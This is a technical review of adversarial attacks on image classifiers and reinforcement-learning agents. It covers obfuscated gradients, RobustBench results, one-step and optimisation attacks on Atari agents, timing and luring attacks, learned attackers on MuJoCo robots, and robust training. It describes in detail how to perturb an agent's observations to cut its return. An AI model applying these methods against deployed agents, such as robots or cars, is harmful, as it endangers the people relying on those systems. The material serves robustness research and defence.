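The study also lists five signs of obfuscated gradients. The first three are that one-step attacks do better than iterated ones, that black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, and that random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. The other two are that raising the limit on perturbation size does not increase the success rate, and that attacks with no limit still fail on some images. Kurakin and colleagues' defended network showed the black-box sign, because examples generated with Inception v4 fooled it more often than examples generated with the network itself.

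These signs need careful interpretation because a defence can combine real robustness with obfuscation, as *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) points out. High accuracy under white-box attacks combined with only fair accuracy under black-box attacks suggests such a mixture. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) also found that the five signs miss some cases of obfuscation. Researchers had begun to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound, including for defences that add random noise to the network.

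### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

AutoAttack avoids several of these failures. Its DLR loss is much less affected by the rounding that protected distilled networks, and Square Attack can succeed where a defence disrupts the gradient. The attacks also need little tuning, so a designer is less likely to choose weak settings by accident.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, tests an adversarially trained network on 50 CIFAR-10 images with attacks of increasing strength. The network's accuracy was 92% without an attack, 58% under a simple PGD attack, and 54% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Adding the DLR loss lowered it to 52%. The benchmark itself uses the full version of AutoAttack, which is slower but more accurate.

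No fixed set of attacks can reliably test every possible defence, so RobustBench restricts which defences it accepts. A network must generally have nonzero gradients with respect to its input, use no randomness when classifying and contain no optimisation loop. Defences that break these rules often only make gradient attacks harder. The restrictions make the standard test more reliable, but they exclude some defences that might work.

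An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. It can be stronger than AutoAttack, but it takes a lot of time and cannot follow a standard procedure. RobustBench therefore treats the two as complementary and records a defence's lowest accuracy under any known attack.

MeanSparse, the second-placed CIFAR-10 entry, modifies an already trained network by suppressing small variations in its internal features around their average values. Its accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but Auto-PGD with BPDA reduced this to 73.10%, below the original network's 73.71%.

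### The best robust accuracies

In April 2026, that unmodified network led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking for max-norm attacks with a budget of 8/255. It classified 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under attack. It was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images.

The table gives the most robust new network from each year in the benchmark's public collection, as listed by Croce and colleagues.

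| Year | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2022 | 91.58% | 65.79% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

These accuracies under attack are upper limits and apply only to small pixel changes. In heavy artificial fog, three adversarially trained networks from the collection were 22.0% to 38.8% accurate, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. However, adversarial training does help on average across many types of image corruption.

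A vision transformer has scored higher than the leader in this ranking. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, and 95.76% on clean images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy was 44.07% under AutoAttack and 82.45% on clean images.

Much of this robustness came from extra training data. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller version of their network with different proportions of synthetic images and tested it against 40-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under attack was 56.85% with only the original training images and 73.77% when 90% of the images were synthetic.

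## How are these attacks applied to an agent that acts over time?

An image classifier handles each picture separately, so a mistake on one has no effect on the next. An agent's actions change what it sees afterwards, so one wrong move can reduce its score long after the perturbation has gone. The first attacks on agents nevertheless treated the agent as a classifier whose labels are actions.

### Observations, actions and rewards

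Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as the last few frames of a video game, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, such as a point scored. The agent's policy is the function that turns observations into actions. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action for the same observation, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability and picks one according to those probabilities.

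The return is the total reward over an episode, such as one game. In Pong, it is the agent's points minus its opponent's, and ranges from −21 to 21. Training usually uses a discounted return, in which a reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much.

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies

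Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′. The value function V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s when the agent follows its own policy.

A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the Q-value of every action and takes the action with the highest value. Two other common algorithms, TRPO and A3C, train a stochastic policy directly. TRPO limits how much each update can change the policy. A3C trains with many copies of the agent in parallel and learns a value function alongside the policy.

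### What can the attacker change?

The attacker changes what the agent sees, but not the world itself. If xₜ is the true observation at time t and δₜ the perturbation, then

aₜ = π(xₜ + δₜ), and sₜ₊₁ is drawn from p(· | sₜ, aₜ),

where π is the policy and p gives the probabilities of the next state. The next state depends on the true state sₜ and the action, so the perturbation can affect the world only by changing the action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car with a wrong GPS reading. The car and the wall are where they always were, but the car plans a route into the wall.

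If an agent chooses each action from its current input alone, a perturbation that leaves the action unchanged has no effect. Other agents carry information forward, so a perturbation can also influence later actions. DreamerV3, for example, updates an internal summary of the past with every frame. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that this summary tends to dilute perturbations computed separately for each frame.

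Zhang and colleagues call their formal model a state-adversarial Markov decision process. For each state, it specifies a set of false observations that the attacker may show the agent, such as all those within a max-norm budget. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) explains that ordinary models of unreliable sensors do not cover this case because they assume fixed probabilities for each observation, while an attacker picks the observation that does the most harm.

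An attack can change which policy is best. Zhang and colleagues construct an environment with three states in which the policy that is best without an attack gets no reward under attack, because the attacker can make it choose the wrong action every time. A policy that acts at random still gets some reward, because it ignores its observations. They also prove that, under attack, there may be no policy that is best in every state.

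They give an upper limit on the damage as well. The loss in value is at most

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R × D,

where R is the size of the largest reward and D is the largest change that an allowed perturbation can make to the policy's action probabilities, measured from 0 to 1. For γ = 0.99, the limit is about 19,800 × R × D. But values always lie between −100R and 100R, so the limit is informative only if D is below about 1%. It supports training policies whose actions hardly change under small perturbations, but it says little about how much an undefended agent will lose.

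An attacker also needs a way to alter the agent's observations. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019) suggest infecting the software that processes camera images with malware, or interfering with a wireless link between a robot and its computer. Behzadan and Munir suggest rearranging objects or lighting them with a laser pointer. Xiao and colleagues consider it more realistic to change the environment, for example the friction of a road, because this needs no access to the agent's software.

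### Turning a policy into a classifier

The one-step attack needs a loss, and a loss needs a label. No one supplies a correct action for each frame of a game, so Huang and colleagues use the action a* that the policy itself prefers:

J(x, a*) = −log π(a* | x).

This matches the version of the attack that uses a classifier's predicted label. It assumes the agent plays well, so pushing it away from its preferred action does harm.

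Attacking a DQN requires one more change, because a DQN gives its best action a probability of 1 and all others 0. The gradient is therefore zero for almost every input, as it is for a classifier's label. Huang and colleagues apply a softmax to the Q-values, treating them like a classifier's logits, to get probabilities that change smoothly. If three actions have Q-values of 2, 1.5 and 1, the softmax gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Only the attacker's calculation uses the softmax, and the agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

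This loss favours any departure from the preferred action, whether or not it lowers the agent's score. Pong has six actions but only three different effects: moving the paddle up, moving it down and doing nothing. An attack can therefore change the chosen action without changing what happens in the game.

### Three limits on the perturbation

Huang and colleagues tried three versions of the one-step attack, one each for the max norm, the L2 norm and the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. In the table, g is the input gradient and d is the number of input values. Each input to their agents is four greyscale frames of 84 × 84 pixels, so d is 28,224.

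| Limit | Perturbation | Size at ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Max norm at most ε | ε sign(g) | Each value changes by 0.001 |
| L2 norm at most ε√d | ε√d g/‖g‖₂ | Total length of 0.168 |
| L1 norm at most εd | Push the values with the largest gradient entries to black or white until the budget runs out | Total change of 28.2 |

The L1 budget in the last row is enough to turn 28 values from fully black to fully white. In Pong, the L1 attack drew a fake ball below the real one. The agent had chosen a good action for the original image, but with the fake ball it missed the real ball and lost the point.

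For the same ε, the L1 version did the most damage. The comparison favours it, however, because the L1 limit allows every perturbation that the L2 limit allows and more, and the L2 limit allows every perturbation that the max-norm limit allows. The pixels that the L1 version changes are also easier to see.

### The Atari experiments

Huang and colleagues attacked agents playing the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game they trained five policies with each of DQN, TRPO and A3C, starting from different random weights. From each set of five they kept up to three that scored within 80% of the best, although some sets, such as A3C on Seaquest, had only one. Each result is the average undiscounted return over ten episodes.

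The attacks worked on every game and every training algorithm. In many cases, a max-norm perturbation of only 0.001 cut the return by half or more. DQN policies were the most vulnerable, especially to the max-norm attack on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. One possible reason is that a DQN always takes its top action, so a tiny change can switch its choice when two Q-values are close, whereas the same change would only slightly shift the probabilities of a stochastic policy. Some of the difference could be due to chance, because there were at most three policies for each combination of game and training algorithm.

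Huang and colleagues found that the attacks also worked when the attacker could train policies in the same game but had no access to the target's weights. Perturbations transferred from another policy trained with the same algorithm did less damage than direct attacks, and those from a policy trained with a different algorithm did even less. In most games, even perturbations transferred between algorithms reduced the return significantly, particularly at larger budgets. L1 perturbations lost very little of their effect when transferred this way, perhaps because a fake ball would mislead almost any Pong player.

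Behzadan and Munir had tested transfer between two DQNs a few weeks earlier and found that more than 70% of perturbations also affected the second network. But they tested 100 separate observations, which shows how often an attack changes an action, not how many points the agent loses.

### Less than one brightness level

Huang and colleagues show how small a perturbation of 0.001 is by pointing out that it disappears when the image is converted to 8 bits. The change is about a quarter of a brightness level, so rounding would restore the original image. This also limits who could use the attack, because the attacker has to change the numbers after the agent's software has converted them to fractions. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack only if it survived rounding, so they would not have counted these successes.

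Agents are also vulnerable to perturbations that remain after rounding. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) used the one-step attack with ε = 0.01, or about 2.6 levels. The attack reduced a DQN's return from 21 to −21 in Pong and from 34 to 0 in Freeway, while random noise of up to the same size had no significant effect. Recent work often uses a budget of one level, as *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does for its PGD baseline on Atari.

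### How much time does the attacker have?

Huang and colleagues chose the one-step attack because it needs little computation, and accepted a somewhat lower success rate. The difference in computation is large when every observation needs a new perturbation. Testing 36 policies for ten episodes under each of three norms takes 1,080 episodes at a single perturbation budget. If each episode has 1,000 observations, the one-step attack needs about a million gradients, and a 20-step attack needs about 20 million.

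For a researcher this only adds computing time, because the game can be paused while the computer works out the next perturbation. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, provide a software library for such tests, in which PGD takes ten steps by default. They note that results are still hard to compare because studies use such different budgets, attack settings and measures.

An attacker who interferes with a running agent has to finish before the next frame. Tekgul and Marchal measured this limit for Atari games, which run at 60 frames per second. The attacker of a DQN playing Pong has 16.3 milliseconds per frame, after allowing for the time the agent needs to respond.

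| Attack on the DQN | Preparation before the game | Time during the game |
|---|---|---|
| One-step, new for each state | None | 1.3 ms per state |
| One perturbation per episode, from its first frames | None | 5.3 s, once |
| One perturbation for all episodes (UAP-S) | 36 s | 0.027 ms per state |

At 1.3 milliseconds per gradient, about 12 gradients fit into the available time. That is enough for a short iterated attack but not for Carlini and Wagner's attack, because 1,000 iterations with a single value of c would take about 1.3 seconds, during which the game shows 78 frames. Xiao and colleagues also classify the one-step attack as fast enough for real time and Carlini and Wagner's as too slow. These times depend on the hardware and network size, but the same constraint applies in current work. Wang and colleagues allow their attacker only a few gradient steps per frame, and their attack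 on DreamerV3 uses eight.

Besides being fast enough, an attacker using the one-step attack must be able to overwrite the agent's memory. The DQN's input consists of four frames, and the attack changes all of them, but the agent has already stored the first three by the time the last one arrives. Tekgul and Marchal consider this access unrealistic, since anyone who had it could replace the stored images outright and would not need adversarial examples. An attacker could change only the newest frame, but would then have to work with whatever the older frames contain.

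An attacker can avoid both problems by preparing a perturbation in advance and adding it to each frame as it arrives. Xiao and colleagues averaged the gradients over the first frames of an episode and used the resulting perturbation for the rest. They call this a real-time attack, but in Tekgul and Marchal's tests on Pong, computing the perturbation took over five seconds, during which the agent acted undisturbed.

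Tekgul and Marchal's UAP-S attack computes its perturbation before the game starts. It collects observations from one episode, keeps those where the choice of action matters most, and uses DeepFool to build a single perturbation that changes the action on at least 95% of them. At budgets of 0.004 and above, UAP-S cut the return by more than half in every Atari experiment, but the one-step attack was more effective in almost all of them. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) attributes the weakness of such methods to the use of the same perturbation for every observation.

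### Choosing when to attack

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, independently studied a similar one-step attack at the same time as Huang and colleagues. They used an A3C agent playing Pong with frames of 42 × 42 pixels.

They first compared the attack with random noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum. Noise of up to 0.02 hardly affected the agent, while noise of up to 0.05 severely reduced its score. The one-step attack worked at much lower levels, including 0.001. Because the random noise could only brighten pixels, part of its effect may have come from making the whole image lighter.

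They then asked whether the attacker has to disturb every frame. With ε = 0.001, they tried three schedules:

- **Attack every tenth frame and leave the others alone.** This was not very effective, probably because the agent could correct a wrong move in the next nine frames.
- **Compute a new perturbation every tenth frame and reuse it until the next one.** This worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. Successive frames of Pong look much alike, so the old perturbation still fits.
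- **Attack only when the value function exceeds 1.4.** The agent's own value function, computed from the unaltered frame, is high when the agent is about to score.

The value-based schedule disturbed an average of 120 frames per episode, compared with 125 for the attack on every tenth frame, but did much more damage. Timing therefore matters as well as strength, a factor that doesn't exist in attacks on single pictures. An attacker who reuses perturbations still has to alter every frame, but has ten times as long to compute each new perturbation.

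These results come from one game and one type of agent. Pong suits the value-based schedule because points depend on the few moments when the ball reaches a paddle. In a game where every step matters equally, the value function would be less useful for choosing when to attack.

### Retraining the agent

Kos and Song also continued training the agent while adding either random noise or one-step perturbations to every frame. Afterwards it resisted one-step attacks much better, even when the perturbations were a different size from those used in training. Training on one-step perturbations seemed to help more than training on noise.

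They tested the retrained agents only against noise and the one-step attack. They acknowledged that optimisation-based attacks might still work, but considered them too slow to be practical against agents. Their slowness may protect an agent from a live attacker, but a perturbation prepared in advance does not have to be computed quickly. Training image classifiers on one-step examples often made them resistant only to that attack, which is another reason for caution.

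Kos and Song's own plots of the policy support the same conclusion. For a single frame, they plotted which action the agent chose as they changed the image along the attack's direction and along a random direction at right angles to it. Small changes to the image often switched the action, even after they merged actions with the same effect. Retraining did not reduce these switches and seemed to increase them.

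Zhang and colleagues later tested adversarial training on DQNs with a stronger attack, ten-step PGD with a budget of one brightness level. Using Behzadan and Munir's method, they trained a Pong agent with perturbations on half of its frames. Its return without an attack fell from 21 to 10.1, and its return under PGD was −21, the same as an undefended agent's. Zhang and colleagues' own method penalises the network during training if a perturbation within the budget could change its top action. An agent trained this way kept its return of 21 under the same attack.

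That protection did not extend far beyond the perturbation budget used in training. When Tekgul and Marchal used the one-step attack on an agent trained with this method, the agent still scored 21 at ε = 0.01, but its average return fell to −14.6 at ε = 0.02.

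## Does a stronger attack on each observation do more damage to an agent?

A stronger attack on each observation often does no more damage to an agent. To do damage, an attack has to change the agent's action, and extra gradient steps can make it do so more reliably. But how far the return then falls depends on which action the agent takes instead and where that action leads. An attack that always forces a harmless mistake lowers the return very little.

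### The cost of a wrong action

Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 2, and the same values come up at each of 20 steps. Ignoring discounting, an attack that forces the second-best action at every step lowers the agent's return by 0.1 each time, or 2 in total. An attack that forces the worst action just once lowers it by 8, four times as much.

The costs add up in this way because of an identity known as the performance difference lemma. Let V(s) be the return the agent expects from state s, and Q(s, a) the return it expects if it takes action a first, in both cases following its own policy undisturbed from then on. If the attack makes the agent take action aₜ in state sₜ, the gap at that step is

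gapₜ = V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ).

On average, Q(sₜ, aₜ) equals the reward rₜ plus V(sₜ₊₁), so the gap is V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁) − rₜ. Adding up the gaps over an episode cancels every V except the first, which leaves V(s₀) minus the total reward. Therefore

lost return = average of [gap₀ + gap₁ + gap₂ + …],

where the average is over episodes played under attack. With discounting, the gap at time t counts γᵗ times as much. For γ = 0.99, the 20 small mistakes cost about 1.8 instead of 2.

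The gaps in this sum belong to the states that the agent visits under attack, so an attacker can do more damage by steering the agent to states where mistakes lose more reward. Suppose the Q-values are 10 for walking on, 9.5 for walking along the edge of a pit and 9 for standing still. An attacker who considers only the current step makes the agent stand still, which lowers its expected return by 1. An attacker who plans ahead sends it along the edge, which loses only 0.5, and then makes it step into the pit, which loses a further 30. The Q-value of 9.5 doesn't include this later loss because it is calculated for an agent that chooses its own actions afterwards.

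### Any wrong action or the worst one?

The one-step attack that Huang and colleagues used on Atari agents lowers the probability of the preferred action, and PGD attacks on DQNs usually do the same. If three actions have Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 2, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.525, 0.475 and 0.0002. The gradient of the loss therefore pushes towards the second action with a weight of 0.475 and towards the worst with a weight of 0.0002. A stronger attack on this loss will force the least harmful mistake more reliably. If it succeeded at every step, the agent would lose 0.1 in Q-value per step. If an attack instead forced the worst action at 2% of steps, the agent would lose an average of 0.16 per step.

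Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, therefore aimed at the action with the lowest Q-value. Their loss is

−log π(a_w | x),

where a_w is that worst action, and the attacker lowers it as in any targeted attack. Their main version computes one gradient and then tries several random distances along its direction. For each trial image it checks which action the agent would take and looks up the Q-value of that action in the true state. It keeps the trial with the lowest value.

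They compared it with three other attacks on agents trained with double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces its tendency to overestimate Q-values. The first added random noise, with the same check on each trial. The second took as many gradient steps as the main version took trials and used the final result without checking it. The third was the one-step attack of Huang and colleagues. The tasks were cart-pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and mountain car, in which it drives an underpowered car up a hill. The main version did the most damage, followed by random noise with the check, and both did more damage than the multi-step and one-step attacks.

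Many gradient steps therefore did worse than a single gradient with a check on the result. The new objective cannot explain this on cart-pole, which has only two actions, because lowering the probability of one raises the probability of the other. The check is a more likely reason. It also benefits from small observations, four numbers on cart-pole and two on mountain car, because a few random trials then cover the possibilities fairly well. They would not cover the 28,224 inputs of an Atari agent. The budgets may also have been unequal, since the printed algorithm for the gradient version leaves out the factor ε that limits the random noise. Pattanaik and colleagues give the results only as plots.

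### More steps against Atari agents

On undefended Atari agents, differences between attacks are hard to see because the weaker ones already do almost all the damage possible. Zhang and colleagues attacked DQNs with ten-step PGD and a budget of one brightness level. The return fell from 21 to −21 in Pong and from 34 to 0 in Freeway, the lowest possible score in each game, and from 1,308 to 56 in Bank Heist. Tekgul and Marchal's one-step attack also reached the minimum in Pong and Freeway, though with a budget about two and a half times as large.

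Zhang and colleagues also attacked agents trained with their own defence, using PGD with 10 steps and then with 50.

| Game | No attack | 10 steps | 50 steps | Actions proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| Bank Heist | 1,235 | 1,232 | 1,235 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 44,638 | 44,732 | 44,678 | 47.5% |

The last column is based on an upper limit on how far any other action's Q-value could rise above that of the top action. If the limit is zero or less, no perturbation within the budget can change the action. In Pong and Freeway this held for every frame of the test episodes, so no attack within the budget, however strong, could have lowered those scores. In RoadRunner more than half of the actions had no such guarantee, yet PGD did no damage. Either those actions were safe anyway or PGD missed the perturbations that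 would have changed them.

This test would have been more demanding if PGD had used random starts and larger steps. It started from the original image, and each step was ε divided by the number of steps, so a pixel could change by the full ε only if its gradient never changed sign. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 50 made each step smaller but didn't let any pixel change by more.

A proof about actions does not easily become a proof about the return. If an attacker can choose between m actions in each of n states, there are mⁿ possible paths to check, which is already over a million for two actions and 20 states. (Zhang and colleagues print the formula as nᵐ, which would give only 400.)

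### Choosing the moment

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked only selected observations but used much more computation on each. They used the max-norm version of Carlini and Wagner's attack to push the agent towards its least-preferred action, and stopped the search once the largest change was below 0.007, or about 1.8 brightness levels.

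Ideally, the attacker would choose both the moments and the perturbations to minimise the return, subject to a limit on the number of frames attacked. An episode of L frames has 2ᴸ possible sets of moments, and each attack changes the frames that follow, so Lin and colleagues used a simple rule instead. They attack when

c(s) = highest action probability − lowest action probability

is above a threshold. For a DQN, the probabilities come from a softmax over the Q-values. In Pong, c is small while the ball is far from the paddle and large when the agent has to move to reach it. In their example, a perturbation at frame 84 made the agent move down instead of up and miss the ball, while one at frame 25 had no effect on the score.

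"Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents" tested DQN and A3C agents on Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert and Chopper Command. On average, attacking 25% of the frames lowered the return as much as attacking all of them. The perturbations were of the same kind in both cases, so fewer attacks were enough because of their timing. DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents in most games, but not in Pong.

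The rule only roughly tracks how much a bad action would hurt the agent. With Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 2, c is about 0.52, while with 10, 2 and 2 it is almost 1. Forcing the worst action lowers the expected return by 8 in both cases, but an attacker using a threshold of 0.6 would skip the first. Kos and Song's rule is to attack when the agent expects a high return, but a state can have a high expected return even if every action in it is equally good, and changing the action there does no damage.

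### Luring the agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues also tried to bring the agent to a particular state, which they call an enchanting attack. This requires a plan as well as perturbations, and the attacker repeats four steps:

1. Sample 2,000 sequences of future actions and use a video-prediction network to predict the final frame of each.
2. Keep the 400 whose final frames are closest to the target, sample new sequences that resemble them, and repeat.
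3. Use Carlini and Wagner's attack to make the agent take the first action of the best sequence.
4. Observe the new state and plan again, in case the agent did something else.

To choose targets that the agent could reach, the researchers let it play for a while, took a series of random actions and recorded where these led. They then returned to the point where the random actions had begun and launched the attack. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, it succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random. The main problem in those games was less accurate video prediction, which better perturbations would not have fixed.

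Lin and colleagues do not report how often an undisturbed agent would have come equally close to the target. This omission matters most for targets only a few steps away, which may look much like the starting frame. They also did not run a one-step attack for comparison. They chose Carlini and Wagner's attack because it had broken several defences, but these agents had no defences, so a one-step attack might have done just as well.

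### The smallest change of action

Korkmaz has also used Carlini and Wagner's attack on agents to find the directions in which a policy is most sensitive. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021), the attack searches for the nearest observation at which the agent's action is no longer its best one. A second method adds a penalty that concentrates the perturbation on fewer pixels. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) uses a version of the attack designed to make the agent take a chosen action.

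The shortest distance to a decision boundary measures how easily an attack can change an agent's action, but it is a poor guide to how much return the agent can lose. If the actions have Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 2, the nearest boundary probably leads to the 9.9 action, which loses little return. An attacker who wants to do damage would use a larger perturbation, within the budget, to make the agent choose the action with a Q-value of 2.

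*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Korkmaz's 2020 version of the fixed-budget momentum attack, which computes each gradient at the point where the accumulated momentum would move the current image. This may improve the search for a perturbation, but it doesn't determine which action the attacker should try to cause.

### The best attacker solves a reinforcement-learning problem

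In Zhang and colleagues' state-adversarial decision process, the strongest possible attack on an agent is exactly the best policy for an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The attacker treats the agent as part of the environment. At each step, it sees the true state s and, as its action, chooses a false observation ŝ from the allowed set B(s). The agent responds to ŝ, the environment moves to its next state, and the attacker receives the negative of the agent's reward.

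Let W(s) be the return that the agent expects under the strongest attack. It satisfies

W(s) = minimum over ŝ in B(s) of the average of [r + γW(s′)],

where the agent draws its action from π(· | ŝ). An attack aimed at the worst action would minimise r + γV(s′) instead, where V assumes that the attack stops after this step. In the earlier example, the state beside the pit has a high V and a low W.

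In a small environment, applying this equation repeatedly to any starting guess for W converges to the correct W. Zhang and colleagues prove that there is a deterministic best attacker against any fixed policy that uses only the current observation.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) solved a case without a neural network. An agent on a grid had to reach a target while avoiding traps, and the attacker could misreport its position by one square. The agent always reached the target without an attack, but repeatedly ran into a trap under the best attack. It processed the observations it received without error, so smoothing a neural network would not have helped. A policy that remembered earlier observations avoided nearly all of the damage.

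### Four ways to attack a simulated robot

Most direct comparisons of attacks on agents use MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to control robots. The robots in the table below have one leg (Hopper), two legs (Walker2d and HalfCheetah) or four (Ant). The agent observes between 11 and 111 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and chooses a force for each motor. The policies were trained with PPO, a common algorithm that, like TRPO, limits how much each update changes the policy. The policy gives an average action for each observation, and the agent adds random variation to it.

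An agent that outputs a force has no wrong label, because it can choose any force and nearby forces have similar effects. Attackers have therefore tried several substitutes for the classification loss.

**The maximal action difference attack (MAD)** looks for the observation that changes the action distribution most. If μ(x) is the average action and Σ the covariance matrix of the random variation, it maximises

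(μ(x) − μ(x̂))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(x) − μ(x̂)).

This difference is zero, its minimum, at the true observation, so its gradient there is also zero. A one-step or iterated attack that started there would therefore leave the observation unchanged. MAD takes many steps and adds random noise to them to move away from this point.

**The critic attack** uses the agent's own estimate of value. Pattanaik and colleagues followed the gradient of Q(x̂, π(x̂)), but Zhang and colleagues point out that this uses the false observation x̂ both as the state being valued and as the input to the policy. The attack may therefore find an observation that looks bad but still leads the agent to a good action. They got better results from lowering Q(x, π(x̂)), the value of the agent's response in the true state x. PPO learns only V, so the critic attack on a PPO agent has to minimise V(x̂), which has the same problem.

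**Robust Sarsa** learns its own Q-function by watching the agent act. Its loss is

[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ × maximum over nearby actions â of [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]².

The first part makes the Q-values agree with the rewards that follow. The second keeps the Q-function from changing sharply with tiny changes in the action. Without it, the attacker may exploit quirks of the learned Q-function that are unrelated to the real return.

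The choice of Q-function can matter more than any change to the search. On one Hopper agent, an attack using the plain Q-function left a return of 2,757, while using the robust one left 779. On an agent that balanced an inverted pendulum, the plain version left the full score of 1,000 and the robust version left 92. On Humanoid, a more complex robot, the plain version did more damage, leaving a return of 716 compared with 1,036 for the robust version.

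**A learned attacker** is a neural network that sees the true state and outputs a perturbation, which is then clipped to the budget. Zhang and colleagues trained one in 2021 with PPO, using the negative of the agent's reward as the attacker's reward. Training requires running the agent many times but doesn't require its gradients. They call this attack "optimal" in quotation marks because a trained network only approximates the best attacker.

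The table gives average returns over 50 episodes. For each robot, all the attacks have the same max-norm budget, between 0.05 and 0.15 on rescaled observations.

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 4,472 | 5,687 | 7,117 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,261 | 5,486 |
| Critic | 1,464 | 3,424 | 4,934 | 5,761 |
| MAD | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,759 | 1,836 |
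| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1,336 | 268 | 489 |
| Learned attacker | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |

The critic attack uses gradients, yet it did less damage than random noise on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. MAD removed 36–74% of the return, Robust Sarsa 70–95%, and the learned attacker 76–115%. Losses can exceed 100% because the robots can earn negative rewards. Robust Sarsa made Ant and HalfCheetah stop moving, and the learned attacker made them go backwards. Nothing in MAD's objective favours either result, since it maximises the change in the action whether that change raises or lowers the return.

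These attacks had equal perturbation budgets but unequal amounts of search. For Robust Sarsa and the learned attacker, Zhang and colleagues report the lowest return over many settings, each with a newly trained network. This selection may account for part of the lead over MAD. It is unlikely to explain a difference of 2,600 points on Ant, but it could explain the 158 points between the top two attacks on Hopper.

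Results also vary between agents trained in the same way. MAD reduced this Walker2d agent's return by 36%, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests a year earlier, it reduced another's by only 3%, from 4,620 to 4,469. Robust Sarsa cut the second agent's return to 914, so an evaluator who had used only MAD would have wrongly called that agent robust.

### Learning to attack an agent that sees images

A learned attacker must output a change to every input value. This is manageable for the 111 numbers that an Ant agent observes, but training becomes very difficult with the 28,224 pixel values that an Atari agent observes. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem by splitting the attack in two. A learned "director" decides how the agent's action probabilities should change, and an "actor" uses the agent's gradients to find a perturbation that produces that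 change. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director chooses at most 18 numbers.

In principle, this does not weaken the attack, because a perturbation can affect the game only by changing the agent's action probabilities. Sun and colleagues also prove that at least one of the strongest attacks always shifts these probabilities as far as the budget allows in some direction. The director therefore needs to choose only the direction, and the actor can always make the largest change the budget allows.

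The quality of the attack on each observation matters again here, because the director's plan works only if the actor can carry it out. The actor has to make a targeted attack, the kind at which one-step methods did worst on image classifiers. A better optimiser should therefore help an attacker who has a plan more than it helps one who just wants the agent to take any wrong action.

Sun and colleagues prove that four earlier types of attack, which all treat each step separately, can each miss the strongest perturbation. They report that their own attack did more damage than previous ones on Atari games and MuJoCo robots, including with very small budgets. Unlike the learned attacker of Zhang and colleagues, their attack needs access to the agent's parameters, so part of any advantage comes from knowing more about the target.

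### Training robots to resist

Training an agent against one attack often fails to protect it from others. The table gives average returns without an attack and under whichever of six attacks did the most damage. The six are those in the previous table plus a black-box attack called Snooping. Because results vary widely, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each combination and reported the one with median robustness.

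| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 → 636 | 4,472 → 1,086 | 5,687 → −872 | 7,117 → −660 |
| On critic attacks | 2,755 → 291 | 4,058 → 733 | 3,469 → −672 | 5,241 → 447 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,705 → 1,076 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 3,632 → 3,028 |
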